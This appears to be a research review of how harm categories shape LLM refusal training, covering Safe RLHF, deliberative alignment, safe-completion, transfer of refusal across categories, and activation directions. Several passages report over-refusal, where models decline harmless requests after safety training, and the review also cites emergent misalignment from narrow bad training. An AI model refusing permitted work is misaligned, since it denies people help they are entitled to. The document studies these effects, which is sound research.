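Training guard models on narrow areas improved their scores in some of those areas, but most of the advantage disappeared once a router had to choose between the specialists. Mo and colleagues compared their specialised classifiers with general ones of the same size, testing both on the specialist's categories. At the smallest size, the specialist scored 94.4 on agent safety and the generalist 80.6. The gap was smaller on social risks, at 70.7 to 68.9, and the generalist did better there at larger sizes. With the router, the largest complete system averaged 71.0 across all categories,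 compared with 70.5 for the best single classifier.

### Fewer test prompts in each category

Guan and colleagues had only 67 test prompts for cybercrime, which makes even the large gaps in the table somewhat uncertain. This is a general cost of fine division, because a test of a fixed size has fewer prompts in each category when there are more categories. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

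p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 25 prompts and an 80% pass rate, the square root is 0.08, and the interval extends about 16 points either side, from 64% to 96%. HarmBench has 25 harassment requests, so a score of 80% on them could come from a nearly perfect model or from one that fails about a third of the time. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each category, which widens the interval to about 25 points either side at the same pass rate. Its upper end is above 100%, a sign that the approximation no longer works well.

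To get within 5 points at the same pass rate, a test needs about 246 prompts per category, or nearly 11,000 for 44 categories. These numbers assume that the prompts are independent. A test that rewords the same requests needs more, because ten rewordings of one request contain much less information than ten different requests.

ATBench's results for individual categories illustrate how little can be learned from a small category. When the agent chose a malicious tool, a small specialised model identified the failure in 5.6% of records, GPT-5.4 in 16.7% and Qwen3.5-397B in 22.2%. These percentages would fit one, three and four correct answers out of 18, in which case GPT-5.4 and Qwen differ by a single record.

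The formula for false alarms also applies to test results. Suppose a developer retrains a model without changing its safety, then tests each category for a change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, with 14 categories, and 90% with 44. A developer who responds to every apparent drop by collecting more refusals in that category would often be reacting to noise.

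Developers can avoid much of this problem by reporting results for broader groups, without shortening the list of categories. They can combine fine categories after a test, but to split a broad one they would have to label its items again. The 44 categories in SORRY-Bench fall into four domains, which average 110 prompts each. At an 80% pass rate, the interval for a group of that size is about plus or minus 7 percentage points.

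## How do labelled categories become pressure to refuse?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. Each step follows a gradient, the direction that most reduces the model's error on a batch of examples. A harm category can influence the gradient by supplying examples, changing an answer's score, or determining which rule a grader applies. Every method below uses categories to supply examples, but only some let the category affect the score.

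### A category's share of the examples

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate N good answers, and n_k of them belong to category k. If each example has one category, the average gradient over the dataset is:

∇L = Σ (n_k / N) × g_k

Here g_k is the average gradient for the examples in category k, and the sum runs over all categories. A category's effect on the model depends on its share of the data and on how much the model still has to learn from it.

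Suppose a dataset pairs 10,000 harmful requests with refusals, and 3,000 of the requests concern fraud while 100 concern animal abuse. For simplicity, suppose also that the model has a separate refusal score for each category, and that q is its chance of refusing a request in that category. With the usual loss, −log q, the gradient on that score has size 1 − q for each request, so the category contributes its share of the dataset multiplied by 1 − q to the average gradient.

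| Category | Share | q at the start | Pull at the start | q later | Pull later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 30% | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Animal abuse | 1% | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.004 |

At the start of training, the combined effect of the fraud examples on the model is 30 times that of the animal abuse examples. Once the model refuses 99% of fraud requests, the fraud examples change it little, and the animal abuse examples have a slightly larger effect despite their small share of the data. The model therefore learns to refuse a rare category mostly late in training, which matters if the developer stops early. It also learns the category unevenly, since 53% of random batches of 64 examples would contain no animal abuse.

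Real models use the same weights for every request, rather than a separate score for each category, so training on fraud examples can also change how a model responds to requests about animal abuse. Measuring how much requires experiments.

Shares in real datasets are often this uneven. Ji and colleagues report that each minor category in BeaverTails makes up less than 6% of the unsafe pairs. Refusals can also have less weight in training than their share of the examples, because many training programs average the loss over words or word fragments, and a refusal is often a single sentence.

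### The refusals in public data

A harm category with no examples in the training data does not directly train a model to refuse. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) searched public training datasets for refusals and labelled 8,650 of them. They found none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although many harm taxonomies include these weapons.

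Many refusals are unrelated to harm. Von Recum and colleagues divided refusals into cases where a model *should not* comply, such as requests for illegal help or private information, and cases where it *cannot*, for example because it can't draw pictures or the user forgot to attach the code. A developer who trains a model on data containing both kinds of refusal teaches it both together.

More than half of the 8,650 refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between real users and various chatbots. A model trained on those conversations learns to imitate refusals that other companies' models produced under those companies' policies. A developer can therefore write a careful harm taxonomy and still import someone else's through ordinary chat data. Other public datasets have the opposite problem, because their builders removed refusals to make models that refuse less.

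The study by Von Recum and colleagues can't establish what share of refusals in public data falls into each category, because they started with known refusals and searched for similar ones, which made unusual refusals easier to miss. The labels are also uncertain. Four people independently labelled 501 deliberately varied cases, and all four chose the same single category in only 27% of them, partly because many refusals are a short apology with no explanation. The annotator has to guess the reason from the request, and a model trained on such examples has to infer it too.

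### Fourteen categories and one cost

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes its own answers, a scoring model based on human judgements rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Annotators who give a single rating have to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. To avoid this, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the BeaverTails annotation scheme, in which annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm.

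The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, with this loss for each pair of answers:

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. The loss shrinks as R scores the better answer further above the worse one.

The harm rankings train a cost model, C. Its loss has a similar comparison, plus a term for each answer's safety label:

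−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two answers' safety labels, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The comparison ranks the answers, and the label terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

The label s reduces the 14 categories to one judgement, so an answer that violates someone's privacy and an answer that helps a terrorist both get +1. The rankings restore little of the lost detail, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt and so rarely compare a privacy violation with terrorism. This loss function would reduce the 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF in the same way.

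Next, training looks for the model with the highest average reward whose average cost, plus a safety margin, is at most zero. Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter rule that every answer must have a cost of zero or less, but replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every answer. In practice, training minimises:

−J_R + λ × J_C

J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost plus the margin, and λ is the weight on harm. Training adjusts λ as it goes. Ji and colleagues, who adapted the method to images in Safe RLHF-V, write the update as:

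ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J_C

The step size is α. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm matters more in the next round. If it is well below the limit, λ falls and training focuses on helpfulness.

Constraining the average cost works well for the total but can hide a rare category. Suppose the answers to 95% of the prompts have a cost of −1, and the answers to the other 5%, all about animal abuse, have a cost of +5. The average is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 5 = −0.70, so with a small margin the model satisfies the constraint while giving a harmful answer to every animal abuse request. Training still penalizes those answers while λ is above zero, but nothing requires their cost to fall below zero.

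*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of rule an expected safety constraint. The general theory that Dai and colleagues build on allows any number of costs, each with its own limit, so a developer could in principle set 14 constraints, one for each category. The rare categories would then need enough examples to train their own cost models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later variants that replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the distribution of costs. These variants limit overall harm more strictly, but they don't set a separate limit for each category.

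Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In GPT-4's evaluations, the method also did better than seven versions with a fixed weight on harm. From the second round, the researchers added new prompts that had successfully attacked the model, so the drop in harmful answers reflects those prompts as well as the constraint.

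Annotators also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference.

### Keeping the category in the grading

In 2024, OpenAI published two methods in which a request's category affects how a grader judges the answer. One, called rule-based rewards, breaks a content policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains threatening language. A rule specifies which statements should be true, and a model checks them to produce part of the reward. Von Recum and colleagues describe the policy as sorting requests by content area and then by category within each area. OpenAI published an example with only four categories, which it called a simplification, and did not release its production policy.

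OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with the other method, deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) summarises how it works. Every safety prompt has a category, and every category has a written specification. A model receives the prompt and the specification, reasons about the rules, and answers. A judge with access to the same specification removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the prompt, reasoning and answer without the specification, so the model has to learn the rules well enough to recall them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model based on whether it was right to refuse.

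With a method like this, unlike in BeaverTails, filing a request under a different heading can change what the model learns. For example, Anthropic's policy exempts staff phishing exercises under computer systems but not under fraud. If a developer trained a model on specifications copied from those two sections, the same request for help with such an exercise could produce a training example that helps under the first heading and one that refuses under the second.

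Developers can also adjust categories after training. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put a marker at the start of every refusal in the training data and a different marker at the start of every ordinary answer. The model learns to predict the marker first. The developer can then have the model refuse only when the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces refusals without retraining.

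In one version, the researchers gave each of five kinds of refusal its own marker and could suppress one kind while leaving the others on. Only one kind concerned safety. The others covered questions that were incomplete, had no definite answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. A developer could presumably add separate markers for fraud and privacy, but the researchers didn't test whether a model can keep such closely related categories apart.

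Jain and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 refusals, with and without about 1,000 harmless requests that resembled the refused ones. When they included the harmless requests, training with the marker gave a better balance between correct and mistaken refusals than training without it. The threshold sets how readily the model refuses, but to rank requests well, the model still needs examples of both requests it should refuse and similar ones it should answer.

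### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues argue that training a model to sort requests into "answer" and "refuse" makes it too sensitive to wording. They asked o3 for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave full details when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made the same request sound more suspicious.

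Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the answer instead. One model rates its safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

Suppose, using illustrative scores, that a full answer to a dangerous request gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and offers a safe alternative might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness rating counts useful alternatives and clear explanations as well as direct answers, so the reward favours refusals that do more than apologise.

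Each prompt in this method still has a category, but the category's specification determines which details make an *answer* unsafe. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to fit. Refusal used to depend on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but no usable procedure. It must still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

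To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic:

| Category | Share of test prompts |
|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 67.13% |
| Hate | 13.65% |
| Sensitive information | 9.81% |
| Erotic content | 9.41% |

In most categories, the safe-completion version was at least as safe as the refusal-trained one. Its largest gains were on illicit requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, and on malicious requests involving hate. It did slightly worse on malicious illicit requests, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in all four categories, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

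Two-thirds of the prompts concern illicit behaviour, so an overall score mostly measures that category. A rise of 1.4 percentage points in safety on illicit behaviour would cancel out a fall of 10 points on erotic content. These proportions are for the test prompts and could differ in the training data.

On malicious requests, the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 point, safety information 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain two points by refusing more constructively. That is a real improvement for users, but the higher score doesn't mean the model did more of what malicious users asked.

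Human reviewers broadly confirmed the results on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement of safety, without OpenAI's policy, and rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30%. The reviewers did not test the other three categories.

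### A current pipeline

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a large model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection trained one copy for coding and other agentic work, and another for safety and alignment. It then trained the final model to learn from both.

The safety copy began with demonstrations covering every harm area in Reflection's policy. As in deliberative alignment, a model was given the policy and answered each request, and a judge discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it discussed general principles instead of reciting the policy. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the demonstrations. Divided equally among 15 harm categories, that would be about 0.1% per category.

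Reinforcement learning came next, with safety tasks making up a fixed 5% of the mixture. Reflection built these tasks to cover every category in its policy. They included ordinary questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and agents using tools. As in Safe RLHF, the categories determined which examples the model saw, but a two-way label determined the score. Here the label marked whether the request was harmful, and the model passed if it answered a harmless request or if it refused or redirected a harmful one.

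Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would pass 83% of the safety tasks, while one that answered everything would pass 17%. This imbalance probably helps explain why, during reinforcement learning, the safety copy's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and its answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Learning from both copies then partly reversed the shift, as refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

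Model size also mattered. In an earlier test, Reflection increased the safety copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and method the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The same taxonomy and examples can therefore produce quite different refusals in a larger model.

The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones in Reflection's own conversation tests. The results depended heavily on how clear the request was:

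| Request | Desired behaviour | Beam's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Comply | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but permissible | Comply | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with an ambiguous or innocent framing | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

These tests concentrate on sensitive subjects. On 100,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, rates similar to those of other open-weight models.

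Across the 15 harm categories, the rate on harmful requests ranged from 83.3% for biological weapons, the category with the most catastrophic potential, to 96.0% for adult sexual content, with fraud at 92.4%. Reflection counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer stays general and leaves out the dangerous details. Biology questions may offer more room for such answers, which could explain the low score. The requests also differ in difficulty between categories, so the gap can't be attributed to the amount of training data.

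OpenAI's safe-completion training can give a high reward to a safe but partial answer to a harmful request, which Beam's scoring rule counts as a failure. Two developers with identical lists of harms could therefore train models that respond differently to the same borderline request, one with a general explanation and the other with a refusal.

### Reasons instead of lists

Anthropic's training has relied less on explicit harm categories from the start. In its 2022 method, an AI model judged answers in place of human annotators, using a set of principles called a constitution. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the constitution's instructions used broad words such as "toxic", "dangerous" and "harmful", and left the model to decide what they covered.

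*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) replaced standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Rules that allow no exceptions still need categories to define what they cover. Anthropic's usage policy continues to group prohibited uses under headings, and any classifier or test that reports results by type of harm needs a list of those types. Even when a model is trained on reasons, someone has to choose the situations in which it practises applying them, and a harm taxonomy is a convenient way to check that the selection isn't too narrow.

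For everything else, explaining why something is wrong could make its category less important. If a model has learned that phishing is wrong because it deceives people and takes what belongs to them, it has grounds to help with an authorised phishing exercise for staff, whether the request falls under fraud or computer security. But outsiders can check a model's refusals against a list more easily than they can check whether it applied a reason correctly.

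## Does refusal learned in one category carry over to others?

A model trained without examples of refused phishing requests may still refuse them if it generalises from the harms it did see. In the experiments described here, mostly on small models, refusal carried over substantially to other kinds of harm, but models trained on one kind usually gave more harmful answers than models trained on many.

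### Five hundred examples of one harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, safety-trained a model on one kind of harm and tested it on others. They use the term "emergent alignment" for cases where narrow safety training makes a model safer in general. It is the converse of emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated tasks.

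The study first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to follow instructions without any safety training. This helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the harmful test requests. The study then trained 12 safer versions of it, each on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for four versions, only harassment for another four, and only illegal acts for the last four.

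Within each group of four, the versions differed in the reasons behind their training answers, which came from four short constitutions:

- The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their results.
- The deontological constitution relies on duties and on rights that no benefit can override.
- The virtuous constitution asks for good judgement, honesty and self-respect.
- The subordinate constitution tells the model to serve human authority and not to set goals of its own.

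To make a training example, the researchers had the helpful-only model answer a harmful request. A much larger model, Hermes 3, then criticised and revised the answer over several rounds to fit one of the constitutions. When the request was for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation, all four final answers were refusals. The reason given in the consequentialist answer was that the plan would erode trust and cooperation, while the reason in the deontological one was the coworker's dignity and rights.

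Del Pinal and colleagues tested every version on 240 HarmBench requests, with five answers to each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers harmful or safe. The table gives the harm rates, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Test requests | Number | Before safety training | Broad data | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 97.6% | 10.1% | 39.3% | 9.0% |
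| Cybercrime | 52 | 89.2% | 12.4% | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| Harassment | 21 | 85.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| General harm | 18 | 95.6% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 93.2% | 6.7% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Misinformation | 54 | 90.7% | 9.1% | 26.7% | 20.5% |
| All | 240 | 92.1% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 13.1% |

Every narrow version was far safer than the starting model in every category. Training on harassment alone removed nearly two-thirds of the harmful answers to cybercrime requests, which include phishing. A developer who left cybercrime out of the training data would therefore probably still get some refusals of phishing requests, though fewer than one who included it.

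Training on more examples of a harm didn't make a model better at refusing requests about it. The models trained on 500 examples of illegal acts gave harmful answers to 9.7% of the requests about illegal activities, compared with 6.7% for the broad models, which presumably saw far fewer such examples. The broad models did better on these requests under all four constitutions. This fits what Guan and colleagues found with preference data.

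### The categories that were really missing

Most results in the table don't strictly test transfer, because one request can involve several harms. A request for help spreading lies about a coworker is harassment but also close to misinformation, so a model trained to refuse harassment may also have been trained on requests that resemble misinformation.

For a stricter test, Del Pinal and colleagues removed one other category from each narrow dataset. Claude and Gemini screened 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers dropped the two that either model flagged. The models also screened 700 prompts about illegal acts for misinformation and flagged none. Chemical and biological harm is therefore held out for the harassment-only models, and misinformation for the illegal-only models.

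| Constitution | Chemical and biological: broad data | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: broad data | Misinformation: illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Virtuous | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

Training on harassment achieved 60% to 78% of the reduction in harm rate that broad training achieved on chemical and biological requests. On misinformation, training on illegal acts achieved 78% to 93% of the reduction from broad training. The starting model's harm rates were 97.6% on the chemical and biological requests and 90.7% on misinformation, so transfer was large in both cases.

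However, the harassment-only models still gave harmful answers to chemical and biological requests 2.3 to 5.2 times as often as the broad models with the same constitution. For dangerous weapons, this comparison matters more than the first, because someone who wants a recipe can ask several times and needs only one usable answer.

The illegal-only models did about as well as the broad ones on chemical and biological requests, with harm rates of 4.8% to 14.3% compared with 7.6% to 13.8%. These results may overstate how well refusal transfers, because the researchers had removed only misinformation from the data on illegal acts, and some of the remaining examples may well have involved making or buying banned substances. The categories also overlap in test data. A separate set of 100 chemical and biological prompts includes a question about where to buy party drugs, which many taxonomies would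 file under illegal acts.

A model may do well on a category missing from a dataset's list because it was trained on similar requests filed under another category. Finding out what a model was trained on therefore requires reading the examples as well as the category names.

Transfer also seems to depend on how similar two harms are. The harassment-only models were weakest on chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, which ask for technical help. They did much better on HarmBench's general category, which includes violence and discrimination. The illegal-only models were weakest on misinformation. This pattern is based on only two training categories, so it still needs testing.

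### What the experiment leaves open

Del Pinal and colleagues measured harmful answers rather than refusals. Their judge, Claude, counted an answer as safe if it refused, gave a warning, changed the subject or stayed too general to act on. They report no human check of these judgements, so any consistent error by Claude would affect all the results.

Del Pinal and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests, so a model that had become reluctant to answer anything would score perfectly on every held-out category. Safety training can cause this kind of general caution. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), a model that reads both text and images answered 91.2% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions before training on safety data alone, and 41.6% afterward. With 5,000 ordinary examples added to the training data, it answered 80.8%. The 500 helpful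 examples in Del Pinal's training sets probably limited this effect, but without testing harmless requests, nobody can tell how much of the transfer was general caution.

The test also left out HarmBench's copyright requests, because even the broad models and larger models with full safety training did badly on them. The researchers suspect that their training prompts contained few good examples on copyright. If so, copyright was in effect a held-out category for all 12 models, and refusal hardly carried over to it. Leaving it out makes transfer look more reliable than it was.

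The comparisons between constitutions are less certain than the overall result. The virtuous model was the safest of the broad models, with a harm rate of 4.4%, but among the models trained on harassment, the consequentialist one was the safest, at 18.5% compared with 22.0% for the virtuous one. Because the rankings change in this way, Del Pinal and colleagues argue that developers should judge a set of principles partly by how well it works on harms outside the training data. This is sensible, but each version appears to come from a single training run, and another run could reorder models that are a few points apart. The significance tests also treat five answers to the same request as independent, which overstates the certainty of the smaller differences. The drop in harm rate from the starting model is large enough that neither problem puts it in doubt.

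### Do the reasons carry over too?

Training on a few hundred answers about harassment taught the models to decline requests and also changed how they talked about right and wrong in general. Del Pinal and colleagues tested them on 360 statements on ethics, none of which resembled the training examples. The two narrow deontological models agreed with deontology 96% and 94% of the time, compared with 63% for the starting model. The two narrow consequentialist models agreed with utilitarianism 84% and 75% of the time, up from 61%.

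The researchers take this as support for the persona selection model, a hypothesis that language models learn to imitate many characters from their original training text, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them. On this account, refusal carries over because the training examples select a character who would object to other harms too.

The results for the other two constitutions fit the hypothesis less clearly. The starting model already agreed with 93% of the virtue ethics items, which left almost no room for change. The broad subordinate model often hedged, and it agreed with deferring to authority less often than the starting model did. All four constitutions, including the subordinate one, produced large transfer, so transfer did not require a particular moral theory.

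Every training answer in this experiment explained why the request was wrong, unlike the stock refusals in some datasets, so it remains unclear whether refusal would carry over without those explanations. A stock refusal contains no principle that could apply to a new harm, although the model might still learn one from the requests. Del Pinal and colleagues could test this by training on the same 500 harassment prompts with stock refusals and comparing the harm rates. The result would matter to developers who rely on transfer to cover gaps in a taxonomy.

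### Evidence from other models

Zong and colleagues ran an earlier version of the missing-category test. They drew two sets of 500 images from their safety dataset, one from all categories and one from every category except privacy, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained without privacy examples still gave no harmful answers to the test images about privacy.

Zong's setup is closer to the situation of a developer whose list has one gap, because the model learned from every category except one, whereas Del Pinal's models learned from a single category and had to cover the rest. Zong's starting point was also easier, because the underlying text model had been through some safety training and already refused most harmful text requests. The new training may have restored this earlier refusal behavior as much as it taught new refusals that carried over to the missing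 category.

Refusal carried over less well from text to images than it did between categories. When Zong and colleagues trained the same model on a text-only safety dataset, it stopped complying with harmful text requests but still answered 85.1% of the harmful questions about harmless images, down only slightly from 87.5%. A complete harm taxonomy wouldn't have fixed this, because the dataset contained no images.

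More recent work covers somewhat larger models. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) adjusted a small part of a model's weights to strengthen refusal in one category at a time, covering crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. They did this in six models with up to 12 billion parameters. The table shows how often two of these models then refused SORRY-Bench requests. Each range spans the results for the five strengthened categories.

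| Requests | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Gemma-3-4B before | Gemma-3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 categories | 75.0% | 88.4% to 96.4% | 54.5% | 77.0% to 87.0% |
| Crime | 88.3% | 95.6% to 98.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% to 93.9% |
| Hate | 76.2% | 86.2% to 96.2% | 65.0% | 83.8% to 93.8% |
| Health | 50.0% | 80.0% to 90.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% to 70.0% |

Strengthening refusal in any one category raised refusals in all the others, and the targeted category often gained no more than the rest. The Llama model refused 86.2% of hate requests when the researchers targeted hate, but 95.0% of hate requests when they targeted crime. The change looked more like a general increase in refusal than one specific to hate.

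The smaller Gemma model lagged on health, where it had refused very little to begin with. All the health scores are multiples of ten, which suggests a set of about ten prompts, so the differences between them mean little. Both models had already been through full safety training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what a model learns from scratch. More refusal isn't always an improvement, since SORRY-Bench includes requests for medical and legal advice that some developers allow.

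These results don't show how far refusal carries over in the much larger models that companies deploy. Emergent misalignment suggests that size could matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for it in 12 open models and found it mostly among the largest, and consistently in only two. If alignment spreads in the same way, results from a 7-billion-parameter model could be a poor guide to one many times its size.

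If alignment spreads in the same way, results from a 7-billion-parameter model might not hold for one many times larger.

### Do models represent harm by category?

Refusal could carry over between categories because a model has one general representation of harm, or because it has many separate but overlapping ones. Researchers can look for either in the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. If harmful prompts in one category consistently shift these numbers in the same way, that shift defines a direction, which researchers can compare with the directions for other categories.

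Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the general part of this signal from the part specific to one category. They used the 11 categories of CatQA and wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in a pair have nearly the same wording but differ in intent. For example, one prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the other asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes.

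The average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in category c gives a direction v_c. Another 100 pairs, drawn from all the categories together, give a general harm direction v_g. The category residual is what remains of v_c after removing its general part:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

Here v̂_g is v_g scaled to length 1, and the product v_c · v̂_g measures how far v_c points in the general direction. In a simplified two-dimensional example, let the general direction be (1, 0) and the privacy direction be (3, 4). The product is 3, so the general part is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 4). The residual is always at right angles to the general direction.

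If a model had only a general representation of harm, the residual would contain only information about the topic, such as the difference between a prompt about money and one about medicine. To test this, Park and colleagues added each residual to the activations of three models as they processed 100 harmless prompts. They then measured how often this caused a model to classify a prompt as potentially harmful, and how often it caused a model to refuse a prompt it would otherwise have answered.

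Some residuals did raise harm judgements on their own. Those for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and fraud, malware, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. CatQA files the phishing email under fraud, so this suggests that a model's harm judgement of the email comes almost entirely from the general signal, and that the fraud residual mostly represents topic.

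The categories with their own harm signal were largely the same across the three models, but the residuals that led to refusal varied more. The table gives rank correlations between pairs of models, where 1 means the 11 categories rank in the same order in both models and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Models compared | Harm judgements | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 |
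| Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.59 |

With only 11 categories, a correlation of 0.59 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. One likely reason for the difference is that models learn what people consider harmful from similar collections of text, while each company decides separately what its model should refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some support for this. In the open model OLMo-3, moral concepts formed during the original training on text, and the refusal mechanism mostly formed afterwards.

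Within a single model, a larger rise in harm judgements can also come with fewer refusals. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused 1.0% of the harmless prompts. The residual for illegal activity raised harm judgements by 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1%.

This separation may help explain why a few hundred examples can have such a broad effect. If a model can already recognise many kinds of harm, such as harassment and fraud, safety training mainly has to connect that recognition to refusal. A connection that uses the general signal would work for other categories too. Nobody has tested this explanation on Del Pinal's models, so it is only a plausible link between two separate sets of results.

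Category signals may also increase the general harm signal. Park and colleagues found that most residuals had this effect in later layers, usually more strongly than random directions, even though the residuals had no general component where the researchers added them. Training on a specific harm may therefore strengthen part of a system shared with other harms, even if the examples have little in common with those harms.

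The study is limited because its three models are similar in size, its categories come from one taxonomy, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". They also had to apply the residuals more strongly in Qwen to get much effect, so effect sizes aren't comparable between models.

### Similar refusals in different words

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of shared and specific parts in refusal itself. The study compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were refusals of harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech or help with crime. Others had nothing to do with safety, such as refusals of incomplete questions or of tasks the model couldn't perform.

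Each kind of refusal had its own direction, and the safety directions tended to be more similar to each other than to the rest. But when the researchers strengthened any one direction, the models refused more of everything, including harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. One produced replies about the model not being human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral objections or professional disclaimers. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of internal features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a larger number of specialised features that affect the wording.

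The main results come from interventions so strong that the models refused nearly every prompt, which would hide most differences in what each direction makes a model refuse. The researchers saw the same general trade-off at lower strengths, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The finding is also about artificial changes to a model's activations, so it doesn't show that a model in ordinary use can't tell fraud from hate speech when it decides whether to answer.

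The wording of a refusal is weak evidence about which harm category led to it, because a refusal that cites privacy may come from much the same internal process as one that cites fraud. Counting the reasons a model gives would therefore be a poor way to find out which parts of a taxonomy shaped its behaviour.

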